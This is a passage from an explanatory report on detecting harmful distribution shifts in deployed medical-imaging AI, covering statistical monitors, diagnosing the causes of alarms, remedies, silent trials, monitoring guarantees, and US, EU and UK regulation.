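2. On further patients with known diagnoses, choose a threshold that catches as many of the large errors as possible, while at most 20% of the patients above it have small errors.
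3. In use, count the share of new patients above the threshold.
4. Raise an alarm when that share is higher than in the reference data by more than a set tolerance and the statistical uncertainty.

The estimator only has to rank most of the large errors above most of the small ones, even if it predicts their size inaccurately. In tests on four datasets, including house prices and a US health survey, the estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but the method still detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% false alarms. On US census data from different states and years, the method detected only 48% of the harmful shifts, but only about 2% of its alarms were false.

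The false-alarm guarantee depends on the assumption that patients who are above the threshold but have small errors do not become more common. For example, say 20% of the reference patients are above the threshold, 16% with large errors and 4% with small ones, and at a new hospital 35% are above it. If at most 4% still have small errors, at least 31% must have large ones, so the model has become much worse. But if the estimator rates easy images from a new scanner as difficult, the share with large errors could still be 16%, and the alarm would be false. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in their experiments, but none of the experiments involved medical images.

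The assumption also does not ensure that the test detects harm. An error estimator trained at familiar hospitals has learned from the mistakes the model makes there. If an unfamiliar scanner's images make sick patients look like healthy ones who are easy to classify, the estimator will predict small errors for them.

Badea and colleagues tried a version of the method on their chest X-rays. Their estimators explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in errors, and the resulting signal predicted the Brier score no better than the simple guess. Because the estimators were so weak, Badea and colleagues do not regard this as a fair test. The result does give buyers a reason to ask how well the error estimator itself performed on hospitals outside its training data.

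### Tracking errors with confirmed diagnoses

If some diagnoses become available, even weeks later, a monitor can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas do this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. The hospital chooses a loss, such as 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, and a tolerance ε for how much worse the average loss may become. The monitor then computes two bounds:

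- U, an upper bound on the average loss in the reference data
- Lₜ, a lower bound on the average loss of the first t new patients

It raises an alarm when Lₜ > U + ε. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct simultaneously with a chosen probability, so staff can check it after every patient without increasing the false-alarm rate. If a shift leaves the loss within the tolerance, the probability that it ever causes an alarm is at most a set level, such as 5%.

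The method's assumptions are comparatively mild. The loss must have a maximum, the patients must be independent, and their diagnoses must be known. The distribution may keep changing, and the method applies whether the shift affects the scanner, the prevalence or the link between image and disease. But the diagnosed patients must be representative of the batch, and they will not be if only flagged patients receive a follow-up.

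Serious harm needs few diagnoses. Take the retinal system from Moorfields, which made the wrong referral decision in 5.5% of 997 patients. For a single check with a 5% false-alarm limit, a simple bound called Hoeffding's inequality gives U = 9.8%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the monitor raises an alarm once the lower bound exceeds 14.8%. The number of diagnoses it typically needs is

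- n = ln(1/0.025) / (2g²)

where g is the difference between the new error rate and 14.8%. At the 46.6% error rate of the Heidelberg scanner, about 19 patients are enough. At an error rate of 20%, it takes about 680. More refined bounds need fewer patients, while checking after every patient requires more. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves a similar relationship for a method that detects when a change began: the expected delay is shorter when the shift does more harm.

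The average over all new patients is slow to reflect a rise in errors after a long period with a low error rate. If the model's error rate is 5.5% over 1,000 patients and then rises to 20%, the overall average takes about 1,800 more patients to reach 14.8%, even without any statistical uncertainty. A hospital can avoid this delay by starting a new test for each batch or scanner, but it must then divide the false-alarm limit among more tests.

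Podkopaev and Ramdas also showed that how a change looks is a poor guide to how much harm it does. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on altered ones. Shifting the digits' position looked harmless, but it was the only alteration that consistently raised the error rate beyond the tolerance of 10 percentage points.

### Making a few diagnoses go further

A small number of confirmed diagnoses can correct a large number of unreliable ones. The method of Zhang and colleagues uses a second model to guess the diagnoses of all the new patients, and estimates the error rate in three parts:

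- estimated error rate = guessed rate among the undiagnosed patients + true rate among the diagnosed patients − guessed rate among the diagnosed patients

Suppose the guesses imply an error rate of 8% among 1,000 undiagnosed patients. Among 50 diagnosed patients, they imply 6%, but the true rate is 16%, so that estimate is 10 percentage points too low. Adding those 10 points to the 8% gives a corrected estimate of 18%.

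The correction makes the estimate right on average, so the false-alarm guarantee holds however poor the guesses are. Better guesses make the estimate more precise and the alarm earlier, and the method can give less weight to poor guesses, which add noise. The method needs some confirmed diagnoses in every round of monitoring. Zhang and colleagues tested it on image classification, language models and telecommunications, but not on patients.

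Dolin, Li and colleagues make the general case for such methods in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. They propose two tests, one for a change in the data and one for a drop in performance beyond a clinically meaningful tolerance. The performance test can also use a fixed minimum, such as a sensitivity of 0.85, which suits a hospital with no comparable earlier figure.

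One proposed way to reduce the number of diagnoses needed is active labelling, in which an algorithm chooses the patients whose diagnoses would be most informative for the test. Such methods can raise the detection rate without invalidating the test. But the error rate among the chosen patients is not a reliable estimate of the error rate for the whole batch, because an algorithm that selects difficult cases more often will make the model look worse than it is.

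Dolin and colleagues also propose testing where the errors occur. Suppose a clinic uses two cameras equally often, with error rates of 5% and 15%. If the rates swap, the average stays at 10%, so a test on the average detects nothing. They would record whether each prediction was correct and test that together with the patient's features, which can reveal that the errors have moved to another group.

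In this scheme, a detected change in the data triggers the performance test. One of the tests for such a change compares patients' features together with their confirmed diagnoses, so it can detect a changed link between image and disease. A hospital that tests only the images, and confirms diagnoses only after an alarm, would miss that kind of change, so it needs to confirm some diagnoses regularly even without an alarm. It also needs to confirm enough of them. If a model is right about all of 20 randomly chosen patients, its error rate in that population could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

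## Finding the cause of an alarm and deciding what happens to the patients

After an alarm, a hospital has to find the cause before it can choose a remedy, because the remedy for one cause can worsen a problem that has another. The search may take days, and someone has to decide immediately whether to keep the model running until it ends. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) lists decisions that a hospital should assign to named people in advance: overriding a single result, suspending the model across a unit, and returning it to use.

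### Start with the data pipeline

The software that carries images from the scanner to the model is the first thing to check, because a fault there can look like a new population and is often easy to fix. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out images from the original data but 0.50 on new patients, where it classified every kidney as obstructed.

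The model performed poorly on the new images mainly because they were PNG files, while the original images were JPEGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs first, the AUC rose to 0.85 with no new training patients. The patients had also changed. Their average age was 35 weeks instead of 61, and 42% of the obstructed kidneys were on the right instead of 36%. But giving the model each child's age and kidney side raised the AUC only to 0.51.

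A hospital can look for such faults by sending old images through the current pipeline and comparing the new outputs with the recorded ones. The patients are the same, so any difference must come from the software. The same method can test updates to the model itself. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), a guide from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, describes an audit that compared two versions of a lung-nodule tool on the same CT scans. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up.

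Rerunning old images cannot detect a change in the scanner, because the images were taken before the change. If the outputs are the same as before, the remaining possible causes are a change in the scanner or in the patients.

### Telling changed images from changed prevalence

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2025), propose a way to separate these causes without diagnoses for the new patients. They distinguish a prevalence change from a covariate shift, their term for a change in the images due to either the scanner or the mix of patients. Their method combines two of the batch tests already described:

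1. Run a KS test on each of the model's output probabilities and an MMD test on image features, with a Bonferroni correction. Stop if nothing is significant.
2. Estimate the new prevalence from the model's outputs, and resample the reference set to match it.
3. Repeat the MMD test. If the features no longer differ, the prevalence change explains the alarm.
4. If they still differ, there is a covariate shift. Repeat the KS tests. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, the prevalence has changed as well.

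Suppose the reference set has 40 X-rays with pneumonia and 960 without, and the estimated prevalence in the new batch is 20%. Keeping the 40 and drawing 160 of the others gives a reference set with the same prevalence.

The researchers tested the method on chest X-rays from Spain, mammograms from the United States, and retinal images from the United States, India and France. They created shifts by changing the proportions of scanners, source datasets, women or diseased patients. With 1,000 chest X-rays, the feature and output tests together detected nearly all the shifts. The feature test alone detected every change in the mix of scanners or sexes but only 65% of changes in disease prevalence. The output test was better at detecting prevalence changes but averaged only 60% over the three kinds of shift. The best features came from a network trained without labels, and ordinary photographs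 were enough to train it.

With 500 images, the method correctly identified 91% of prevalence changes, 87% of covariate shifts and 75% of mixtures of the two. These are good results for a method that needs no diagnoses, but its mistakes may not be random. Step 2 assumes that sick patients look the same as before. The scanner in the earlier example hides the disease in most sick patients, so step 2 will estimate that the prevalence has fallen from 10% to 2% when it has not changed. If the feature test detects the new scanner, the method will report a mixture. If the test doesn't detect it, the method will report only a prevalence change, and the clinic will have no reason to suspect that it is missing sick patients.

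The method also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient group. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding statistics from the file headers. A hospital with several scanners can also compare their images. If patients go to whichever scanner is free and only one scanner's images have changed, the patients are an unlikely cause. The method does not check for a changed link between image and disease, which *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* calls concept drift.

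### Limiting the response to one scanner

Once staff have traced the alarm to one scanner, the rest of the hospital can usually keep using the model. Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026), in *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*, illustrate this with a graph for a single scanner. Each week, the monitor compares the model's predictions with a baseline from the start of deployment, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

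- JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Here P is the distribution of the predictions at baseline and Q is their current distribution. The divergence is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If a model flagged 10% of patients at baseline and now flags 30%, the divergence is 0.047.

In the illustration, the scanner receives a software update in week 6, and the divergence passes the alarm threshold in week 7. In week 8, staff investigate and roll back the update on that scanner only. They pause the triage model while they correct errors in the image preprocessing, then retest the model and turn it back on. The divergence is back to normal in week 10. The timing suggests that the update caused the shift, but the staff made two changes at about the same time, so the graph cannot show whether the rollback or the corrected preprocessing solved the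 problem.

A hospital cannot always undo a software update. AuntMinnie's *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* describes an update to a tool that measures calcium in the heart's arteries. After the update, the average score in patients without stents fell from 452.7 to 288.5, which could make patients at risk of heart disease seem to be at lower risk than they are. The hospital could not simply return to the old version and had to work with the vendor on what to do next. A buyer would do well to have the contract cover returning to an earlier version.

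Other hospitals may be about to install the same update. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore asks departments to share their audit findings and keeps a register showing which British hospitals use the same tool.

### Patients the model has already assessed

In the illustration, up to two weeks passed between the update and the pause. At 100 patients a week, up to about 200 people may have wrong results, including some from before the batch that caused the alarm, so the review should go back to the start of the shift. The scanner's update log may give the date. If it doesn't, the last day on which the running total in a CUSUM chart was zero can serve as an estimate.

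Staff should first re-read the images of patients whom the model did not flag. In the earlier example, where the clinic's sensitivity had fallen to 0.26, all 74 missed patients were among the 884 out of 1,000 without a flag. If the cause was a preprocessing fault, the clinic can run the corrected model on the stored images and re-read only those that are newly flagged. With its sensitivity back at 0.90, the model would pick up about 65 of the 74, and clinicians would have to re-read the images of at most about 160 patients instead of 884. If the scanner never recorded the signs of disease, rerunning the model won't help and the patients need a new scan.

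### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Action | When it is suitable | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with a warning | A local check has found the difference harmless | Staff may ignore the warning |
| Have clinicians read without the model | The cause is unknown and enough readers are available | Reading takes longer |
| Re-read earlier cases | The model may have missed patients | Readers have less time for new patients |
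| Recalibrate | Prevalence has changed, or a scanner moves the scores but keeps patients in the right order | It can do harm if the cause is a different one |
| Retrain | The model ranks patients worse on a new scanner or population, or the link between image and disease has changed | It requires local diagnoses and a new validation |
| Switch off for one scanner or group | The harm is serious and there is no quick fix | Patients lose the benefit of the model |

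Recalibration for a changed prevalence shows why the cause matters. If the prevalence moves from π to π′, Bayes' rule gives the corrected odds of disease:

- new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

Correcting for a fall in prevalence from 10% to 2% lowers a patient's predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.16. This correction is right if the disease has become rarer. If a faulty scanner has only made the disease seem rarer, the correction further lowers the scores of sick patients whose scores are already too low, and the clinic misses more of them.

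A scanner can also move everyone's scores in the same direction. In a case from the Royal College of Radiologists, a breast-screening model recalled three times as many women after a software upgrade to the mammography machine. A new threshold for the upgraded version brought the recall rate back down while sensitivity remained high. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, expect that a new threshold can correct for moderate drift but that large changes in imaging may require retraining. The AUC helps to distinguish these cases because it does not depend on the threshold. If the AUC has not fallen, a new threshold may be enough. No threshold can help if the AUC is 0.50, as it was for the kidney model.

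Sometimes a new threshold solves only part of the problem. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested a commercial model on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. With the same threshold for all three, the model flagged 90.5% of the cancers on the Siemens and GE machines but only 65.7% on the Philips machine. A separate threshold raised the Philips figure to 77.1%, or 27 of 35 cancers, while radiologists found 33. The researchers conclude that a screening programme may have to stop using the model on such a machine. The evidence is thin, since the 95% interval around 77.1% runs from 60% to 90%. The comparison also favours the radiologists, since most of these cancers are in the data only because radiologists found them.

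A useful warning would state which scores are suspicious on each machine, not just tell radiologists to be careful. In the same study, the median score of cancers that the radiologists detected was 75 on the Siemens machine and 28 on the Philips machine. A radiologist used to the Siemens machine may find a score of 28 on the Philips machine reassuring.

When a model ranks patients badly because it was never trained on scans from their type of scanner, retraining can work well. At Moorfields, it worked with only 152 scans from the new device.

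### How many local patients a check needs

Before restoring the model, the hospital should check it against confirmed diagnoses. Suppose it detects 90 of 100 diseased patients. With p = 0.90, n = 100 and z = 1.96, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval for the sensitivity:

- [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The interval runs from 0.83 to 0.94, so the model may be as good as before, or it may miss one sick patient in six. At a prevalence of 5%, finding 100 diseased patients means testing about 2,000 people, which takes 100 days in a clinic that sees 20 a day. Narrowing the interval to between 0.87 and 0.93 takes four times as many patients, or 400 days. Specificity is much easier to measure because the same 2,000 people include 1,900 healthy ones. If the model is right about 90% of the healthy patients, the interval is 0.89 to 0.91.

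Severe harm shows up sooner. After ten days, the clinic will have seen about ten diseased patients. If the model has detected only three of them, the upper end of the interval is 0.60, which is low enough to justify keeping the model switched off.

A hospital can shorten the wait by testing the model on its stored data, which *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) recommends doing before a limited trial and full use. The hospital could pick out 100 diseased patients from its records in a few days, as long as the images come from the scanner and software version now in use. But only patients whom clinicians diagnosed are labeled as diseased in those records. If the model tends to miss the same patients the clinicians missed, its measured sensitivity will be too high.

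Once the model is back in use, staff can track how often it disagrees with the radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that a rise in the disagreement rate from 3% to 8% over two audits of collapsed-lung cases could prompt a review of those cases and closer monitoring. If each audit covered 100 cases, disagreements would have risen from 3 to 8, which could easily be chance, but the same percentages with 500 cases in each would be strong evidence of a change.

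### Running the model silently first

A silent trial, also called shadow mode, lets a new hospital test its first batch of patients and get any alarm before the model affects anyone's care. The model assesses real patients as they arrive, but clinicians do not see its results. At 20 patients a day, a batch of 200 takes ten days. If the model passes, those patients can become the hospital's own reference set. Comparing the model's diagnoses with the clinicians' is also fairer than it would be in live use, because the clinicians have not seen the model's answers.

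Kelly and colleagues ran Google's breast-screening model silently at 12 sites of two London screening services, on 9,266 women. They had set its thresholds using images from about eight years earlier. After two weeks, the model had flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Both rates exceeded the researchers' target of no more than two percentage points above the human reader, so they changed the thresholds. The model's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, while the human rate was 4.7% at both services, so only the first service met the target. In live use, the original thresholds would have sent many more healthy women into further review.

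The recall rate was available within two weeks because it needs no diagnoses. The AUC, which is calculated from diagnoses, was 0.98, the same as in the older data, so the model still ranked the women as well as before. The run lasted about two months and included 73 cancers, too few to compare the model's sensitivity between patient groups.

*High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent trial can test accuracy and technical reliability on incoming cases but cannot directly show whether the model saves pathologists time. It also cannot show how clinicians will react to the results. Many trials don't establish accuracy properly either. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for running them. Most reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer described checking the outputs against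 clinical findings at the hospital running the trial.

Waiting also has a drawback, because patients do not benefit from the model during a silent trial. A hospital could run the model silently for the ten days the batch test needs, then for a few months allow it only to add referrals to those clinicians make. A patient the model misses would then be no worse off than without it, as long as clinicians do not become less careful because the model is there.

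### When a monitor keeps rejecting the same patients

A monitor that blocks unfamiliar batches will block some populations far more often than others. In the retinal images from California, a batch from a small minority was easier to detect than one from the majority. The model may still work well for patients in an unfamiliar batch. In that study, its sensitivity was highest for Indian patients, yet such a monitor could block its use at a clinic that treats only Indian patients.

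Whether blocking a batch protects its patients depends on the care they would get instead. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people have a disease, and the model would detect 35 of them. If specialists read the images instead and detect 45, blocking the batch saves ten people from a missed diagnosis. If the images come from a screening camp and nobody else will read them, all 50 go undiagnosed when the batch is blocked.

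*The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* (Vandersluis and Savulescu, 2024) defends using a model only for the groups in which it is known to be accurate. Including people under-represented in the training data can harm them, while withholding the model until it works equally well for everyone would lead to deaths in the groups it already serves well. The objection is that selective use gives the newest service to people who already have the best service, and that the exclusion may never end. If the monitor blocks every batch from a population and nobody follows up the patients, the hospital never collects the diagnoses that would make the population familiar.

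Vandersluis and Savulescu propose to deal with this injustice outside the algorithm. They want hospitals to tell patients what is not known about the model's accuracy, offer extra services to the excluded groups, and urgently collect data from them. A hypothetical case from the Royal College of Radiologists shows how an extra service could work. An emergency department uses a model to move urgent head scans up the radiologist's list, but the model is not approved for children, and a child with bleeding in the brain waits for hours. The department then keeps the model for adults and moves every child's head scan to the top of the list. This works because children are a minority of the patients. In a clinic where the monitor rejects everyone, giving all the patients priority would have no effect, and the equivalent service would be more specialists.

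The hospital can also keep running the model silently on the batches it blocks, confirm the diagnoses, and set a date to reconsider the decision. For small groups, many hospitals will have to collect data together, because a single hospital will not see enough cancers. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150–200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or 10,000–15,000 examinations. At the cancer rate in their silent trial, finding 150 cancers would require about 19,000 examinations. Their older data, from 115,973 women, included only 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity, so reaching 150 would require data from about 830,000 women in total. Vandersluis and Savulescu call for regulation and, where necessary, government funding to keep the delay for excluded groups as short as possible.

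## What a monitor would have to guarantee, and what regulators require

To judge a monitor, a hospital needs numbers that its staff can check: how often alarms will be false, how large a loss of accuracy must be for the monitor to detect it, and how many patients the model may assess before the alarm. A vendor's statement that the monitor detects drift isn't enough. As of December 2026, the rules in the US, the EU and the UK leave those numbers to the manufacturer.

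### A guarantee in five clauses

Take a hospital that sends the retinal screening model 200 patients a night, 10% of whom have the disease. The hospital checked the model when it installed it and found a sensitivity of 0.90. Each night, experts confirm the diagnoses of 40 patients drawn at random, whether or not the model flagged them, and the results arrive within 14 days. A guarantee for this hospital could read:

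1. While nothing has changed, the monitor raises at most one false alarm a year on average.
2. If the model's sensitivity falls by five points, to 0.85, a test for small losses detects the fall at least 80% of the time. If the sensitivity falls to 0.50, a test for large losses detects it at least 90% of the time.
3. With the same probabilities, the alarm comes within 28,000 patients of a fall to 0.85, and within 4,800 patients of a fall to 0.50.
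4. Until a scanner or clinic has supplied 20 confirmed cases of disease, the monitor reports it as untested and a clinician reads every image from it.
5. The first three clauses hold only under a stated list of assumptions, and only if the hospital supplies 14,600 randomly chosen, confirmed diagnoses a year.

Three tests share the limit on false alarms.

| Test | How often it runs | When it raises an alarm | False alarms a year |
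|---|---|---|---|
| Batch test on the images | Every night | The p-value is 0.001 or less | 0.37 |
| Test for large losses | About every 5 nights | The model missed at least 7 of 20 diseased patients | 0.17 |
| Test for small losses | About every 62 nights | The model missed at least 33 of 250 diseased patients | 0.36 |

The total is 0.9 a year. Averages add up even if the tests are correlated, so the hospital doesn't need to know how often two of them raise a false alarm together.

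### The false-alarm limit

Permutation tests, control charts and martingales can all limit false alarms, but each depends on an assumption about what an ordinary night looks like. If patients seen on the same night resemble each other, a test that shuffles individual patients will raise more false alarms than the limit in the table.

Ranking whole nights avoids this if the nights are exchangeable, but reaching a p-value of 0.001 requires 999 earlier nights, or almost three years of data. Until it has that many, the hospital has to assume either that patients are exchangeable across nights or that the nightly values follow a known distribution.

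The tests for lost sensitivity also depend on the starting value. If the model's sensitivity at this hospital had been 0.88 all along, the test for small losses would raise nearly two false alarms a year instead of 0.36.

### Detecting a loss of five points

A monitor cannot guarantee detection from unlabelled images alone. The hospital would need labels to check whether an error estimator or a confidence score still works on the new data.

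With labels, the calculation is simple. To tell a sensitivity of p₀ from one of p₁, a test needs roughly this many diseased patients:

- n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

z₁ depends on the false-alarm rate of each test and z₂ on the detection rate. With p₀ = 0.90, p₁ = 0.85, a false-alarm rate of 6% and a detection rate of 80%, n is about 235, so 250 leaves a small margin. Detecting a ten-point loss would require an n of only about 65. The guarantee therefore has to state the size of the loss, since a vendor who promises to detect "a decline in performance" could mean five points or ten.

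At a prevalence of 10%, finding 250 diseased patients takes 2,500 confirmed diagnoses, which have to include unflagged patients. The method of Zhang and colleagues, which adds guessed diagnoses, can reduce the number of confirmed diagnoses needed if the guesses are good.

The expert diagnoses must also be as reliable as those used to measure the original sensitivity of 0.90. Suppose the experts now wrongly diagnose disease in 1% of healthy people. Among 1,000 patients, they would record 109 cases instead of 100. The model would flag about 91 of them, made up of 90 real cases and one of the nine healthy people. Its measured sensitivity would fall to 0.83 even though the model had not changed, and the test for small losses would probably raise an alarm.

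### How many patients pass before the alarm

The test for small losses uses 40 confirmed diagnoses a night, so one test covers about 62 nights, or 12,500 patients. A shift can begin just after a test period has started, so the limit has to allow for two periods plus the 2,800 patients who arrive during the 14-day wait for diagnoses, a total of 27,800 patients. For the test for large losses, two periods of 1,000 patients and the same wait give a limit of 4,800.

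Both limits allow considerable harm. Of 28,000 patients, 2,800 have the disease, and if sensitivity falls by five points, the model misses about 140 more of them. A fall in sensitivity to 0.50 lasts for only 4,800 patients but adds about 190 missed cases. More than half of those 4,800 arrive while the hospital is waiting for diagnoses, so confirming diagnoses faster would help more than a better statistical test.

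Of the three tests, only a batch test on the images could raise an alarm on the first night, when a fall to 0.50 has added about eight missed patients. It can do so only if the cause shows in the images and is large enough to detect. No method can be guaranteed to detect every harmful shift, so the guarantee sets a false-alarm limit for the batch test but no detection rate.

### Batches too small to test

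A scanner with three patients a day would take 67 days to supply 20 cases of disease, even if experts confirmed every diagnosis. Testing earlier hardly helps, because a model with a sensitivity of 0.90 misses two diseased patients in a row 1% of the time, which is more than the 0.24% that the test for large losses allows. With only two cases, that test could therefore never raise an alarm, even if the model missed both.

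Many monitors would show such a scanner as green because no alarm has triggered. Reporting it as untested is more honest, but a person still has to decide what happens to its patients, because no statistical method can. In the guarantee above, clinicians read the images. The hospital could also pool the scanner's data with data from others of the same model, if it is willing to assume that they perform alike.

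A clinic that sees 20 patients a day has a similar problem with small losses. If its experts confirm one diagnosis in five, finding 250 cases takes 625 days. Confirming every diagnosis shortens this to 125 days, but then the model saves the experts no work. For most small clinics, a realistic guarantee would cover only large losses.

### A guarantee on average can hide a failing hospital

All these numbers apply to one hospital that collects its own labels. A vendor may instead offer a guarantee that holds on average over hospitals, which is cheaper and much weaker. Let cₖ be how often the model's prediction set contains the true diagnosis at hospital k. For a company with 100 hospitals of equal size, the two promises are:

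- on average: (c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₀₀)/100 ≥ 95%
- for each hospital: cₖ ≥ 95% for every k

Prediction sets that are right 95% of the time at every hospital are also right 95% of the time on average across hospitals, but the reverse isn't always true. If the sets are always right at 95 hospitals and always wrong at five others, the average is still 95%, but every patient at those five gets a wrong set.

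The average failure rate across hospitals limits how many of them can have a high rate. By Markov's inequality, the share of hospitals at or above a given failure rate is at most the average divided by that rate. If the average is 5%, at most 10% of hospitals can have a failure rate of 50% or more, and at most 20% can have a rate of 25% or more. Hierarchical conformal prediction gives a guarantee on average, and even the stronger guarantee from Duchi and colleagues allows some hospitals to fail.

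Validating a model at more hospitals supports a claim about how many hospitals it fails at. If a company tests its model thoroughly at hospitals drawn at random from its customers and finds no failures, it needs 59 hospitals to conclude with 95% confidence that the model fails at fewer than 5% of all its customers, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With 12 hospitals and no failures, the model could still be failing at as many as 22% of customers at the same confidence level.

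To promise a minimum level of performance at every hospital, the company needs either labels from each one or an assumption that rules out poor performance at any of them. If each hospital needed as many labels as the guarantee above, 100 hospitals would need 1.46 million labels a year.

### Repeated batches are not independent chances

Vendors may argue that a missed shift matters little because the monitor will test again the next night. Suppose a batch test detects 80% of harmful shifts on the first night. If the nightly results were independent, the probability of missing a shift five nights in a row would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

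But the scanner, the patient population, the features and the reference set are the same every night. If the features reflect the change at eight in ten affected hospitals and not at all at the other two, the monitor misses 20% of the shifts on the first night. It still misses them after a hundred nights, apart from any it flags by chance.

More generally, let dₖ be the nightly detection rate at affected hospital k. If the nights at each hospital are otherwise independent, the probability of missing a shift on all m nights is the average of (1 − dₖ)ᵐ over the affected hospitals. This is never smaller than (1 − d)ᵐ, where d is the average detection rate. For example, if the rate is 95% at half the hospitals and 65% at the rest, the probability of missing a shift on all five nights is 0.26%, about eight times what it would be if every hospital had the average rate of 80%.

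Collecting more nights helps when the features record a small change that one batch is too noisy to show, but not when they miss the change entirely. Labelled tests avoid this limitation because they measure the loss in performance directly. If the sensitivity is 0.85 and experts draw the patients at random, two successive tests of 250 cases are close to independent, and the probability that both miss the loss is about 0.19², or 4%. A vendor should therefore state the detection rate after one night and after thirty, measured on whole hospitals that it kept out of development.

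### The FDA's plans cover changes to the model

The US FDA's most detailed rules on keeping a model safe after approval concern changes by the manufacturer. A predetermined change control plan lists future changes, such as retraining on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which followed a first final version in December 2024.

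Under the 2024 guidance, the manufacturer proposes the performance measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria for each change, and the FDA reviews them. If a retrained model fails its criteria, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. In one example, a manufacturer wants fewer false alarms from software that warns of instability in intensive-care patients, but the sensitivity has to stay within a margin of its earlier value. The guidance writes the earlier value as "y%" and the margin as "z%", leaving the manufacturer to propose the numbers.

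The FDA allows the plan to include local changes based on the characteristics of a particular clinical site, provided the manufacturer explains in the plan what would justify them. A manufacturer could use this to set a separate threshold for a hospital whose scanner shifts all the scores. In its guidance, the FDA also asks how many sites will supply data and where they are, but it sets no minimum.

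An appendix lists questions about whether the manufacturer has a risk-based plan to monitor real-world performance and, if not, why none is necessary. The list also covers how the manufacturer will identify changes in patient subgroups, track misdiagnoses that do not count as adverse events, and decide when to return to an earlier version. But the guidance requires no test at each hospital and sets no limit on false alarms or missed patients.

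The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. According to the FDA, departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court order. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that US law also allows a plan to include performance requirements. The FDA could therefore make a threshold binding for one device by authorising a plan that contains it. But a plan covers changes to the model, which stays the same when a hospital replaces its scanner, and the manufacturer may not know about the replacement.

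The FDA has asked how to fill this gap. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) says that many devices are tested mainly retrospectively or on static benchmarks, which cannot predict how a model will behave in a changing clinic. The FDA asks hospitals and companies what triggers a closer assessment and how they define a decline in performance. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) dates the request to 30 September, and the comment period closed on 1 December 2025. The request states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy.

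Broader FDA guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, in draft since January 2025, also addresses monitoring after deployment, MedTech Dive reported in April 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The FDA is moving towards lighter approval. In January 2026, its commissioner signalled a deregulatory framework for AI that would stress monitoring after a product is on sale, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026). If approval requires less evidence, more depends on monitoring, for which the numbers do not yet exist.

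### The EU and the UK require surveillance without fixing the numbers

The Medical Device Regulation, one of two EU laws that cover diagnostic models, has applied since May 2021. Its Article 83 requires manufacturers to run a surveillance system that can identify when they need to take preventive or corrective action. Koch and colleagues describe how batch tests would fit into this system. The manufacturer, rather than an outside auditor, would collect the images its model receives in use and periodically compare them with the clinical validation data.

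Article 88 of the regulation comes closest to setting a statistical trigger. It requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in incidents that are not individually serious, if the increase could affect the balance of benefit and risk. But the manufacturer chooses the statistical method and the observation period, and because the rule counts incidents, it leaves out missed diagnoses that nobody discovers.

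The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include many diagnostic models. As adopted in 2024, it applies those duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so buyers should check which date is in force when they sign a contract. The Act lets manufacturers make changes without a new assessment if they described those changes in advance. However, Afdideh and colleagues find no EU equivalent of the FDA's plans, and it remains unclear which changes are large enough to need a new assessment.

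Afdideh and colleagues also conclude that US and EU rules specify what manufacturers must do but not how. Neither system specifies which measures should trigger an update or a return to an earlier version, what level of performance is unacceptable, or how to test for drift with statistical rigour. The researchers chose the thresholds in AEGIS as illustrations, and say that a real product would have to derive its thresholds from a formal risk analysis.

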